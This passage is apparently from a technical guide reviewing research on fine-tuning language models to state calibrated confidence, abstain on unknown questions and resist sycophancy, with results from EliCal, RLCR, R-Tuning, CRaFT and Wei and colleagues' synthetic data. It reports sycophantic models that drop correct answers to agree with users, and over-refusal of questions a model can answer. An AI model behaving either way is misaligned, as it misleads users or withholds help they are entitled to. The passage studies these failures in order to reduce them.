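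This seems to conflict with the finding that 1,000 graded examples are nearly as good as 20,000. The difference may be that Kapoor and colleagues asked their models a question in ordinary language, which a language model can already partly answer, whereas a confidence head starts untrained. They also gave their models the proposed answer along with the question. A developer with only a thousand labels may therefore do better with a yes-or-no question than with a new head, though no direct comparison settles this.

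### What the labels add and how far the result transfers

The 1,000 labels help much more on some datasets than on others, which the averages hide. On TriviaQA, self-consistency alone scores 90.20, better than EliCal's 87.51. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, self-consistency scores only 55.40 because agreement between samples is almost unrelated to whether the answer is right. EliCal's first stage learns from that same agreement and scores 54.36, and the second stage raises the score to 82.05. Self-consistency is a poor guide when a model repeats the same mistake instead of making scattered guesses, and correctness labels distinguish the two cases.

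EliCal's average AUROC is about as high on unfamiliar datasets as on familiar ones, partly because of PopQA. The averages weight each dataset by its size, and PopQA has 43% of the unfamiliar questions and an AUROC of 91.74. On the other four unfamiliar datasets, EliCal scores between 78.09 and 80.11. This is still 7 to 11 points better than training on 1,000 labels alone, so the advantage of stage one does transfer. The unfamiliar datasets are also fairly similar to the familiar ones, since most of the questions in both groups come from Wikipedia and ask for a short free-form answer.

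MMLU is a harder test because its questions are multiple-choice. EliCal ranked MMLU answers better than training on labels alone, even when both used all the labels. This suggests that a model learns something more general from stage one, where it predicts its own consistency, than from predicting its grades on particular datasets.

The calibration errors in the paper's appendix support the same conclusion. With 1,000 labels, EliCal's average ECE was 0.05 on familiar datasets and 0.06 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.15 and 0.12 for labels alone. Ni and colleagues describe the two methods as having similarly low ECE in most cases, but at this number of labels, using labels alone gives two to three times the error. Thermometer, which rescales the model's probabilities without changing their source, had almost the same ECE as EliCal, at 0.06 and 0.07, but its AUROC was only 59.48 and 63.88.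 It had lowered the confidence in every answer until the average matched the model's accuracy, much like the model that gives 60% to everything.

The size of the benefit depends on the model. With 1,000 labels, EliCal also did well on familiar datasets with Qwen2.5-14B (83.30) and Qwen2.5-32B (84.39). With Llama-3-8B it reached 79.54, only two points above sampling 20 answers and nearly four below training on all labels. The researchers chose which version of each trained model to keep based on its results on the familiar test sets, which probably inflates those figures a little, so the results on unfamiliar datasets are better evidence.

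### Confidence beside the answer or inside it

EliCal has no measured loss of accuracy because it doesn't train the model to answer questions. It freezes the original weights, so the model's answers are unchanged if the developer switches the adapters off while it writes them. Kapoor and colleagues likewise use one set of weights to answer and another to estimate confidence. A developer whose main worry is capability loss has a strong reason to separate answering from confidence estimation.

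A confidence head doesn't change the model's own words, so a reply may present an answer as plain fact even when the head puts it at 30%. The application has to show the number to the user or use it to trigger a search or an abstention. The system as a whole can be well calibrated even though the model is no more honest than before. EliCal also estimates confidence for the question rather than for each answer, so good and bad answers to the same question get the same score.

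Training the model to state its confidence in the reply solves this problem, but because the same weights produce both the confidence and the answer, training can change both. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Qwen3-14B to estimate confidence, using graded answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then sampled 20 responses per question, replaced the confidence stated in each with the classifier's estimate, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on a selection of the edited responses.

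One of their examples asks which UK city was European City of Culture in 1990. The correct answer is Glasgow, but the model answered York with 85% confidence. The edited response still says York, with confidence lowered to 66%. That is closer to honest, though the researchers don't try to correct the answer itself in this kind of training.

The expected calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other question sets. A version that gave all responses to a question the same confidence reached 0.099 on those other sets. As a control, Xi and colleagues trained on the responses without editing the confidence numbers. That model remained almost as badly calibrated as the original, so the improvement came from the new numbers rather than the extra training.

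They also found that the classifier's estimates were better training targets than the share of sampled answers that were correct, even though that share more accurately measures how often the model is right. They attribute this to variation in the share that isn't reflected in the model's internal state, which the model can only memorise. This supports the idea that confidence training works best when it teaches the model to put into words something it already represents.

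### Uncertainty without correctness labels

UNIT, a method from *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to report its uncertainty without tying that uncertainty to correctness. It starts with existing instruction data from LIMA and from LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers. For each factual claim in a response, it measures how much probability the model assigns to wordings that contradict the claim. It then labels the quarter of claims with the highest scores as uncertain.

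One version, UNIT-ref, keeps each response and adds a "reflection" section that lists the uncertain claims. The researchers fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 16 combinations of model and data and tested them on biographies and on descriptions of obscure subjects. The models learned to identify their own uncertain claims fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 57–72%, where 50% is chance. Balanced accuracy averages the share of uncertain claims the model lists and the share of certain claims it leaves out. But the lists had a balanced accuracy of only 50–55% at identifying false claims.

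Most of this gap comes from the uncertainty measure. Even with the true scores and the best possible threshold, balanced accuracy on false claims rarely exceeded 65%. These models became more honest by the definition used here, since they reported doubts they really had, but those doubts were of little use for finding errors. EliCal's second stage addresses this weakness, and it suggests that a developer who uses uncertainty data without correctness labels is skipping the cheapest part of the process.

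UNIT-ref's effect on the answers themselves is uncertain. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference from ordinary fine-tuning in how truthful or informative the answers were once the reflection was removed. But in individual runs, the share of true claims in biographies changed by anything from −5.4 to +7.7 points, so a developer training one model could end up with less accurate answers or more accurate ones.

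The other version, UNIT-cut, deletes the uncertain claims from the training responses. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on all of LFRQA, this raised the share of true claims in biographies from 50% to 71%. The model made fewer false claims partly by giving less information. When a judge compared its answers with those of a model trained on LIMA, the model's informativeness score (its win rate plus half its tie rate) fell from 15.6% to 10.0%.

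### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target confidence for every example. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model try different answers and confidence levels, scores each attempt and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward for factual and mathematical questions follows ordinary test grading, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

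R = a − (q − a)²

where a is again 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as p² − (q − p)². The model can increase it by choosing an answer that is more likely to be right, which raises p, and by stating a confidence q that equals p.

The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty would also reward calibration, but it is so severe that an honest 30% guess would have an expected reward of about −0.31, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

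The reward is also closely related to the threshold scoring described earlier, in which the penalty for an error grows as the required confidence rises. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that, if a system answers whenever its stated confidence reaches the threshold t and abstains otherwise, the RLCR reward is exactly twice the system's average score over all thresholds. That paper's scoring rule is the earlier rule multiplied by 1 − t. A developer who doesn't know how much errors will harm future users can therefore train for every threshold at once.

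Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some of the supporting paragraphs from two thirds of them so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They compared the RLCR model with one trained the same way under the ordinary reward, both with and without a separate confidence classifier. The "other tasks" results are averages over six datasets not used in training.

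| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Compared with the untrained model, RLCR raised accuracy by 22 points on HotpotQA and by 3 on the other tasks. The ordinary reward raised HotpotQA accuracy by 23 points, so RLCR's gain there shouldn't be credited to training for calibration. Adding the Brier penalty to the ordinary reward lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and raised it by 2.3 on the other tasks. On those other tasks, ordinary training made calibration worse and RLCR improved it, although RLCR's ECE of 0.21 still means that confidence and accuracy differ by 21 points on average.

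The separate classifier does nearly as well on ECE and leaves the answers unchanged. It is worse at ranking answers on the other tasks, where its AUROC is 0.58 compared with 0.68 for RLCR, and it requires running a second large model. RLCR, however, needs known answers for all 20,000 questions, twenty times as many as EliCal's second stage.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out a further limit of this training, which can learn only from confidence levels the model happens to try. If the model states 95% confidence in every attempt at a question, the rewards differ only by whether the answer was right, and the model gets no signal that 40% would have scored better. The training may therefore help least with models that start out certain of everything, which are the ones that most need it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026)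 proposes replacing the number written in the reply with a readout that training can adjust directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number but also uses the confidence expressed during the model's reasoning, with the stated aim of improving calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned one version of the model on 500 examples to help it begin reasoning about its uncertainty. Each example was one of the model's own solutions followed by an analysis of the uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. After reinforcement learning, this version had the best calibration of all the methods they compared, but its accuracy on tasks outside mathematics dropped significantly. The version trained without the 500 examples stayed slightly above the original model's accuracy on those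 tasks. They suspect that the brief supervised stage caused the model to lose some of its existing knowledge.

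## Teaching a model to say "I don't know" without refusing what it knows

When a model states its confidence in an answer, users can decide whether to rely on it. They lose that choice when the model abstains instead, and a model that misjudges when to abstain can withhold correct answers as well as give wrong ones. Training a model to decline more questions is easy, but training it to decline only the ones it would get wrong is much harder.

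### Sorting questions by the model's own answers

The basic procedure comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*:

1. Ask the model every question in a set with known answers.
2. Compare its responses with the correct answers. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. Write a target response for each question that reflects which set it is in.
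4. Fine-tune the model on both sets together.

Step 3 has two versions. The main one keeps the correct answer in every target, followed by a question about whether the model is sure of it and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The other, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer to each uncertain question with an expression such as "The answer is unknown". Only R-Tuning-R teaches abstention. The main version gives a two-level confidence estimate, but it also trains the model to produce answers it didn't know.

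As with any honesty data, the labels have to come from the model being trained. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat 13B answered 73.7% of their TriviaQA test questions correctly and InternLM-Chat-7B answered 41.9%. If a developer trained the InternLM model on labels based on the Llama model's answers, at least 31.8% of the questions would be labeled "known" even though the InternLM model gets them wrong, which would encourage it to guess. Training the Llama model on the InternLM model's labels would teach it to say it doesn't know the answers to at least 31.8% of the questions when it does.

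A single attempt is also weak evidence of what a model knows, especially on multiple-choice questions. Before training, LLaMA-7B answered 26.8% of the questions correctly on one part of MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Many of its correct answers to the questions labeled "certain" were therefore probably lucky guesses. After training with R-Tuning-R, it answered only 9.6% of the questions and got 46% of those right.

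Asking each question several times gives a better estimate of whether the model knows the answer. For a variant called R-Tuning-U, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured how much they varied, using the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples giving each distinct answer. They labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. Like self-consistency, this method needs no answer key, but it misses mistakes the model makes repeatedly. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than sorting by correctness did in all six tests on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, but in only two of six on MMLU.

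### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on three sets of questions that have no answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal. The R-Tuning models refused 87–99% of them, while models fine-tuned in the ordinary way refused 1–35%. The difference is large, but a model that refused every question, including those it could answer, would score 100% on this test.

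Yang and colleagues use two scores to avoid this problem. Both compare the model's responses before and after training:

- **Prudence** is the share of unknown questions that the trained model declines. Unknown questions are those the model didn't answer correctly before training and still doesn't.
- **Over-conservativeness** is the share of known questions that it declines. Known questions are those it answered correctly before training.

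The combined honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before training (the known questions) and 400 wrongly (the unknown ones). After training, it declines 90 of the known questions and 300 of the unknown ones, and answers the other 100 unknown questions wrongly. Its prudence is 300/400, or 75%, and its over-conservativeness is 90/600, or 15%. The combined score averages prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, giving (0.75 + 0.85)/2 = 0.80. A model that declines everything or nothing scores 0.50, as does one that declines at random, on average. The score exceeds 0.50 only if the model declines a larger share of unknown questions than of known ones.

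This score doesn't fall when the model loses knowledge. If the model still answers 510 of the known questions but now gets 60 of them wrong, its score remains 0.80. Yang and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows another problem with a counterexample. Two models each start with 50 right and 50 wrong answers. After training, both have 30 right answers, but the first has 20 wrong answers and the second has 15. The second model makes fewer errors, but its combined score is slightly lower (0.794 versus 0.80) because it declines more questions that it used to answer correctly.

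Zhu and colleagues propose a Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) instead. They define it geometrically, but it simplifies to

THS = C − (C₀/W₀) · W

where C and W are the shares of correct and wrong answers after training, and C₀ and W₀ are the shares before. If the original model never abstained, this is the threshold scoring described earlier, with the required confidence t set to the model's original accuracy. An error therefore costs about 2 points for a model that started at 67% accuracy, but only 0.67 for one that started at 40%. A developer who knows how much errors harm users should set the cost from that instead.

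### Results from 8,000 questions

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, drawn from a pool in which the model's first answer was right for half the questions. They sampled ten more answers to each question and, in most versions, counted it as known if at least one of the ten was correct. Every model below except the one in the first row had an instruction that allowed it to say it couldn't answer.

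| Training | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Combined score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 73.7% |
| None, instruction only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 0.61 | 64.7% |
| Control: correct answers instead of refusals | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 71.5% |
| Plain answers and refusals | 47.7% | 9.9% | 0.69 | 71.3% |
| Answers with confidence phrases, and refusals | 58.9% | 10.7% | 0.74 | 73.3% |
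| Ten examples per question | 67.7% | 15.9% | 0.76 | 68.9% |

The control used the same questions and never abstained, so the refusals in the data caused the change. Training on plain answers and refusals also beat the instruction alone on every measure in the table. The version with the highest combined score made each of the ten sampled answers a separate example and replaced the wrong ones with refusals. That makes about 80,000 training examples, far more than a small dataset as defined here.

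Accuracy alone doesn't show most of the over-refusal in the version with confidence phrases. That version declined 10.7% of known questions, or 7.9% of all questions, but its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Two things could explain the difference. Yang and colleagues count a response as accurate if it contains the right answer, even alongside an apology for not knowing it, and the model may also have correctly answered some questions it used to get wrong.

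The result recurs in five other models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. On these, the version with confidence phrases scored between 0.69 and 0.74, with over-conservativeness between 6.5% and 15.8%.

### Caution transfers better than judgement

On another dataset, Natural Questions, the version with confidence phrases kept a combined score of 0.69. The prudence score of the version with ten examples per question fell only slightly, to 64.7%, but its over-conservativeness rose from 15.9% to 24.4%.

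The R-Tuning-R results show the same pattern more strongly. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on 5,575 ParaRel questions and reported how many questions the trained model answered and how many of those the original model got right. From these figures, we can calculate that on new questions from the same domains, the trained model declined 84% of the questions the original model got wrong and 17% of those it got right. On unfamiliar domains, it declined about the same share of the questions the original model got wrong (86%), but more than twice the share of those it got right (40%).

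Yang and colleagues also asked who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not know. The version with confidence phrases declined 79.9% of these questions, compared with 28.9% for the original model with the instruction alone. The same version declined only 3.6% of 1,000 easy questions that the model had written itself and answered correctly. These results are encouraging, but users also ask many questions of intermediate difficulty, where over-refusal is more likely.

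To find out whether training made the model less helpful, Yang and colleagues gave it 1,320 requests for tasks such as summaries, stories and code. GPT-4's average rating on a ten-point scale barely changed, from 8.62 before training to 8.61 for the version with confidence phrases and 8.56 for the one with ten examples per question. A second automatic judge also found little difference. However, GPT-4's ratings for code fell from 6.11 to about 5.7 for both versions, although the second judge did not find a consistent drop. The researchers left out the instruction that allowed the model to decline, so the test provides little evidence about how a product with that instruction in its system prompt would handle ordinary requests.

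### Why models decline questions they can answer

Zhu and colleagues identify two causes of over-refusal in data sorted by correctness. The first, which they call static conflict, occurs when two questions produce nearly the same internal state in a model, but it gets one right and the other wrong. The training data then pair one question with an answer and the other with a refusal, and the model may learn to refuse both. They argue that this happens because a tiny change in internal state can switch the model's answer from right to wrong, while its certainty changes gradually.

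Dynamic conflict arises because training changes what the model can answer. The developer fixes the labels before training, so some examples keep teaching the model to decline questions it could now answer correctly. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. They then retested it on the questions it had originally answered correctly less than half the time. Its chance of answering correctly rose on 69% of these questions in MMLU but only 12% in TriviaQA. These percentages include even small rises, so many of the questions that improved may still have been unknown to the model.

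The R-Tuning results show how fixed labels can reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly. LLaMA-13B got 41.5% of familiar ParaRel questions right before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers raised this to 66.5%, perhaps partly by teaching the model what kind of answer to give. R-Tuning-R, which labelled questions using the original model's answers, produced a model that answered only 38% of all questions correctly.

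Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, changes which examples go into the training set:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is.
2. Train a copy briefly on questions the model already knows well, then measure again.
3. Discard unknown questions on which the copy did no worse than the original, since their labels may go out of date.
4. From the known questions, keep those with the most certain answers. From the remaining unknown ones, keep those with the least certain answers.
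5. Train the original model on this selection.

They used 5,000 examples for MMLU and 10,000 for TriviaQA. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with refusals making up the rest. ARC-c tests transfer from MMLU, and Natural Questions tests transfer from TriviaQA.

| Test | Original | Instruction only | Sorted by correctness | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
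| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 50.0 / 17.0 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| ARC-c | 80.6 / 19.5 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 31.1 / 38.6 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT had a higher THS than sorting by correctness on all four tests, both for this model and for Llama 2 7B Chat. But it gave fewer correct answers in seven of those eight comparisons, so it is better described as improving the trade-off between correct answers and errors than as fixing over-refusal. On MMLU, CRaFT reduced correct answers by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12 points. That is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer is at least 0.88 times as valuable as giving a correct one.

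Briefly training a copy of the model also didn't always help. Leaving that step out gave a slightly higher THS for Llama 2 on MMLU and ARC-c, though a lower one in the other six comparisons. On Natural Questions, telling Llama 3 that it could decline gave a THS of 5.0, compared with 0.4 for CRaFT. That is a good reason for developers to test the instruction on unfamiliar questions before trying either kind of training.

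### How many examples should be refusals?

Raising the share of refusals in the training data makes a model decline more questions, whether or not it knows the answers. Yang and colleagues tested this on a fixed set of questions. They first counted a question as known if at least one of ten sampled answers was correct, then raised the requirement to all ten, which turned more of the training targets into refusals. Both prudence and over-conservativeness rose, so the requirement mainly controls how cautious the model is.

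In R-Tuning-R, the share of refusals in the training data depends on how many questions the original model gets wrong. On MMLU, refusals made up roughly 79% of the data for a 3-billion-parameter model, 73% for LLaMA-7B and 59% for LLaMA-13B. After training, these models answered 5.8%, 9.6% and 42.5% of questions from familiar subjects, respectively. The models also differ in ability, so the share of refusals can't explain the whole difference. Still, a developer whose model fails most of the questions should probably not use all those failures as refusal examples. Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every answer in both of the methods they compared, which may have contributed to the large loss of correct answers on TriviaQA.

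Adding a few questions can have a large effect when they introduce a new format. After training on TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues' models almost never declined multiple-choice questions, so the researchers added 284 MMLU questions to the original 8,000. In the version with ten examples per question, prudence on MMLU rose from 9.5% to 79.0%, but over-conservativeness rose from 4.2% to 44.6% and accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. The combined score still improved, from 0.53 to 0.67. The version with confidence phrases changed much less, with prudence reaching 14.6% and over-conservativeness 5.3%.

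The labelling rules may explain this difference. A model that guesses independently among four options gets at least one of ten attempts right 94% of the time. When training uses confidence phrases, one correct attempt is enough for a question to count as known, so nearly all guessed questions still have an answer as their target. When training uses ten examples per question, about three quarters of the targets for a guessed question are refusals. For multiple-choice data, a question should therefore count as known only if the model answers it correctly well above the rate expected from guessing.

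### Errors that resemble knowledge

All these methods assume that a model can learn to recognise its own errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this depends heavily on the type of error. A model may make up a birthplace for a person it knows nothing about. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned that he is strongly associated with that city. The same association helps it answer correctly when asked where he studied.

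Cheang and colleagues separated these errors using 12,293 factual prompts. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if blocking changed the prediction more than it did for correct answers on average, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

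They then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made one type of error, and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. The table shows how often the trained models refused 200 test questions of each type.

| Refusal examples used in training | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unassociated errors | 82% | 28% |
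| 1,000 associated errors | 23.5% | 33% |

The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. That is about the same as the 28% for associated errors, so it had not learned to tell these errors apart from correct answers. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate by only 5 points.

The model's internal states suggest why. Classifiers trained on them separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.93, but reached only 0.69 for associated errors. The internal states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which it does both when it answers correctly and when it makes an associated error.

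More data of the usual kind will therefore probably not solve the problem. More unassociated errors would improve a skill the model already has, and the result for associated errors gives little reason to expect that adding more would help much. The experiment used only one dataset size, though, so a much larger set might still help. Correctness labels sometimes reveal repeated mistakes, as they did for EliCal on questions that combine several facts, perhaps because models tend to get certain kinds of question wrong. CRaFT is unlikely to help because it keeps the unknown questions with the least certain answers, so it tends to leave out associated errors, which usually come with high certainty.

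The results also depend on how popular the test subjects are. For the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of the model's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated ones. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. A refusal dataset tested on obscure subjects could therefore look effective and still miss many of the errors that users see. The developer should report refusal rates for popular and obscure subjects separately, and check answers about popular subjects against an outside source.

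### Refusal with retrieved documents

Many applications search for documents and add them to the question. This can correct a false association, but it also changes which questions the model should decline. The model should answer when the documents contain an answer it didn't know, and it should still use what it already knows when the documents are irrelevant.

Irrelevant documents cause over-refusal. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested Qwen models on Chinese questions and Llama models on English ones, mainly at around 7 billion parameters. Given ten irrelevant documents, the models refused many more of the questions they could answer reliably without them. When the models did answer, their confidence was also less reliable. On one English test, the Brier score for confidence based on agreement between samples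 worsened from 0.127 without documents to 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones. Replacing one of the ten with a relevant document lowered it to 0.026.

R-Tuning made over-refusal worse in this setting, probably because its labels reflect what the model knows without documents. In-context fine-tuning reduced it. This method puts both relevant and irrelevant documents in the training prompts and uses a refusal as the target when the model doesn't know the answer even with the documents. But better refusals did not always improve calibration or overall accuracy. The researchers got better overall answers by combining a refusal-trained model with a separate rule that uses the model's uncertainty to decide whether to answer with the documents, answer without them or abstain. The main lesson for developers is to label training questions under the conditions in which people will use the model, including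 the poor search results it will sometimes receive.

### Requests beyond the model's abilities

Some requests call for a model to admit a limit on what it can do rather than on what it knows. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HonestLLM*, collected 930 of them in the HoneSet dataset. People wrote the initial requests, GPT-4 produced variations, and human annotators filtered the results. The six categories cover live information, missing or false information in the request, specialist tasks, physical sensing, images and sound, and questions that treat the model as a person. One example is a request for a YouTube channel's current subscriber count.

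A developer can label many of these requests without sampling answers, because a model without web access can't look up a live number, no matter what facts it has learned. But Gao and colleagues consider language models without external tools, so a developer whose model can search the web or read images has to review the labels before using them.

A bare refusal is honest here but not very helpful. The researchers found that training for honesty and helpfulness at the same time gave poor results, so they trained in two stages using direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The first stage pairs honest responses with dishonest ones. The second pairs two honest responses, one of which is better overall, for example because it explains the limit and suggests what the user could do instead.

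Gao and colleagues report that this two-stage training improved a score combining honesty and helpfulness by 65.3% for Llama 3 8B and 124.7% for Mistral 7B. These gains are relative and may come partly from more helpful explanations rather than more honest ones. The researchers also tried a method without training, in which the model first writes out what is confusing about a request and then revises its answer.

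HoneSet contains only requests that the model should not try to answer directly, so it can't measure over-refusal. A developer using it should add similar requests that the model can fulfil, such as explaining how to find a channel's subscriber count.

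## Training a model to keep a correct answer when the user disagrees

A model that answers a question correctly may still take the answer back when the user objects. Training data meant to reduce sycophancy therefore has to include the user's opinion, which most calibration and abstention data leaves out, and show the model giving the same answer regardless of that opinion. Such examples are easy to write, but it is harder to teach the model to disregard unsupported opinions without also teaching it to disregard users who are right.

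### How training produces sycophancy

Developers train most chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the chat model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Human evaluators often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, as Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) note in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to agreement.

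Even a slight preference for agreement among evaluators can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose evaluators choose a wrong answer that agrees with the user over a correct one that doesn't in 55% of pairs. The usual kind of reward model then scores the agreeing answer higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. RLHF normally includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.20/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, so a model that wrongly agreed 20% of the time before training would do so about 65% of the time afterward.

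RLHF is not the only cause of sycophancy. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models and the Flan-PaLM versions, which had further supervised training on instructions. The test questions covered politics, philosophy and language research and had no correct answer, and each prompt began by revealing the user's view. Instruction training made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat that view 26.0% more often. Repetition also increased with model size, by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and a further 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that instruction data may not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions. If so, a developer who collects no human preference data can still accidentally make a model more sycophantic.

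### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

Wei and colleagues also developed the remedy that later studies have rerun. They generate each training example from existing data:

1. Take a labelled text from a public dataset and turn it into a claim that is true or false. A film review labelled as positive becomes "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment", or the same claim with "is not".
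2. Invent a user with a name, an age and a doctorate in linguistics, who agrees or disagrees with the claim at random.
3. Ask whether the model agrees with the claim, with the two options in random order.
4. Use the correct option as the target, whatever the user said.

The claims came from 17 datasets with more than 1.7 million labelled texts in total, covering tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase and irony. The user's position is random, so the user is right about half the time. A model that always agreed or always disagreed with the user would get about half the examples wrong, so the model has to judge the claim itself to do well.

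Training a model to keep a correct answer only works if the model can tell whether the claim is true. If it can't, it has no way to predict which option is correct, so training teaches it to agree or disagree with the user at random. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues tested each model on 100,000 examples with the user's opinion removed. They kept only the examples it answered correctly, so each model had its own training set. With this filter, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM rejected false claims almost perfectly in a later test, but it behaved erratically when trained without the filter.

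The filter lets lucky guesses through, because a guess between two options is right half the time. If a model knows 60% of the claims and guesses the rest, it answers 80% correctly, and a quarter of the examples that pass the filter are guesses. The 8-billion-parameter model scored close to chance on the claims, so nearly all of its training examples may have been guesses. Asking about each claim several times, as with abstention data, and changing the order of the options each time would catch many of these guesses.

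### Simple data in large amounts

Wei and colleagues mixed five parts of the new data with one part ordinary instruction data, which guards against forgetting. For clearly false claims, a mixture with only 16% new data was enough to change the larger models' behaviour substantially. For questions of opinion, sycophancy fell further as the share of new data rose, with the largest reductions above 66%.

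Wei and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with 32 sequences in each, or 32,000 sequences in total. At a ratio of five new sequences to one old, about 26,700 of these would be new data. The number of examples is higher because they packed several short examples into each sequence. The method therefore used at least three times the ten thousand examples that count as a small dataset here. It is often described as lightweight, which is accurate for computing time, since the smallest model took about 20 minutes to train on 64 chips.

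Less training might have been enough for some purposes, since most of the improvement on false claims came within 500 steps, or 16,000 sequences. On questions of opinion, sycophancy fell for about 1,000 steps and then gradually rose again, so more training on the same simple examples can undo part of the gain.

### Transfer to false sums and to opinions

The training data contained no mathematics. To test whether the training transferred, Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and presented them with and without the agreement of a user who claimed to be a professor of mathematics. Before training, all but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected the sums nearly every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. After training, the larger models rejected almost all the sums in both cases.

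The smallest model, by contrast, accepted every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect it was too small to judge the training claims, which would fit with the many guesses that must have passed its filter.

Sycophancy also fell on questions of opinion, which the training data had not included. The four models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The effect was modest, and it was larger on questions about language research, whose wording resembled the training examples. All the training prompts followed a single template, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a user who objects in the middle of a conversation.

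The checks on general ability are better than in most studies of this kind because they include a control fine-tune. After training with the sycophancy data, average scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 points. The control, another 1,000 steps on ordinary instruction data alone, changed them by between −3.6 and +0.7 points, so there is no sign that the sycophancy data did more harm than other training. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the largest loss was 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the control.

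The test is too small to support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the changes do not reflect any real difference in ability. In the version of MMLU they used, some subjects had only 11 questions, so one answer changes the score for such a subject by 9 points. A true loss of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Training on the model's own answer

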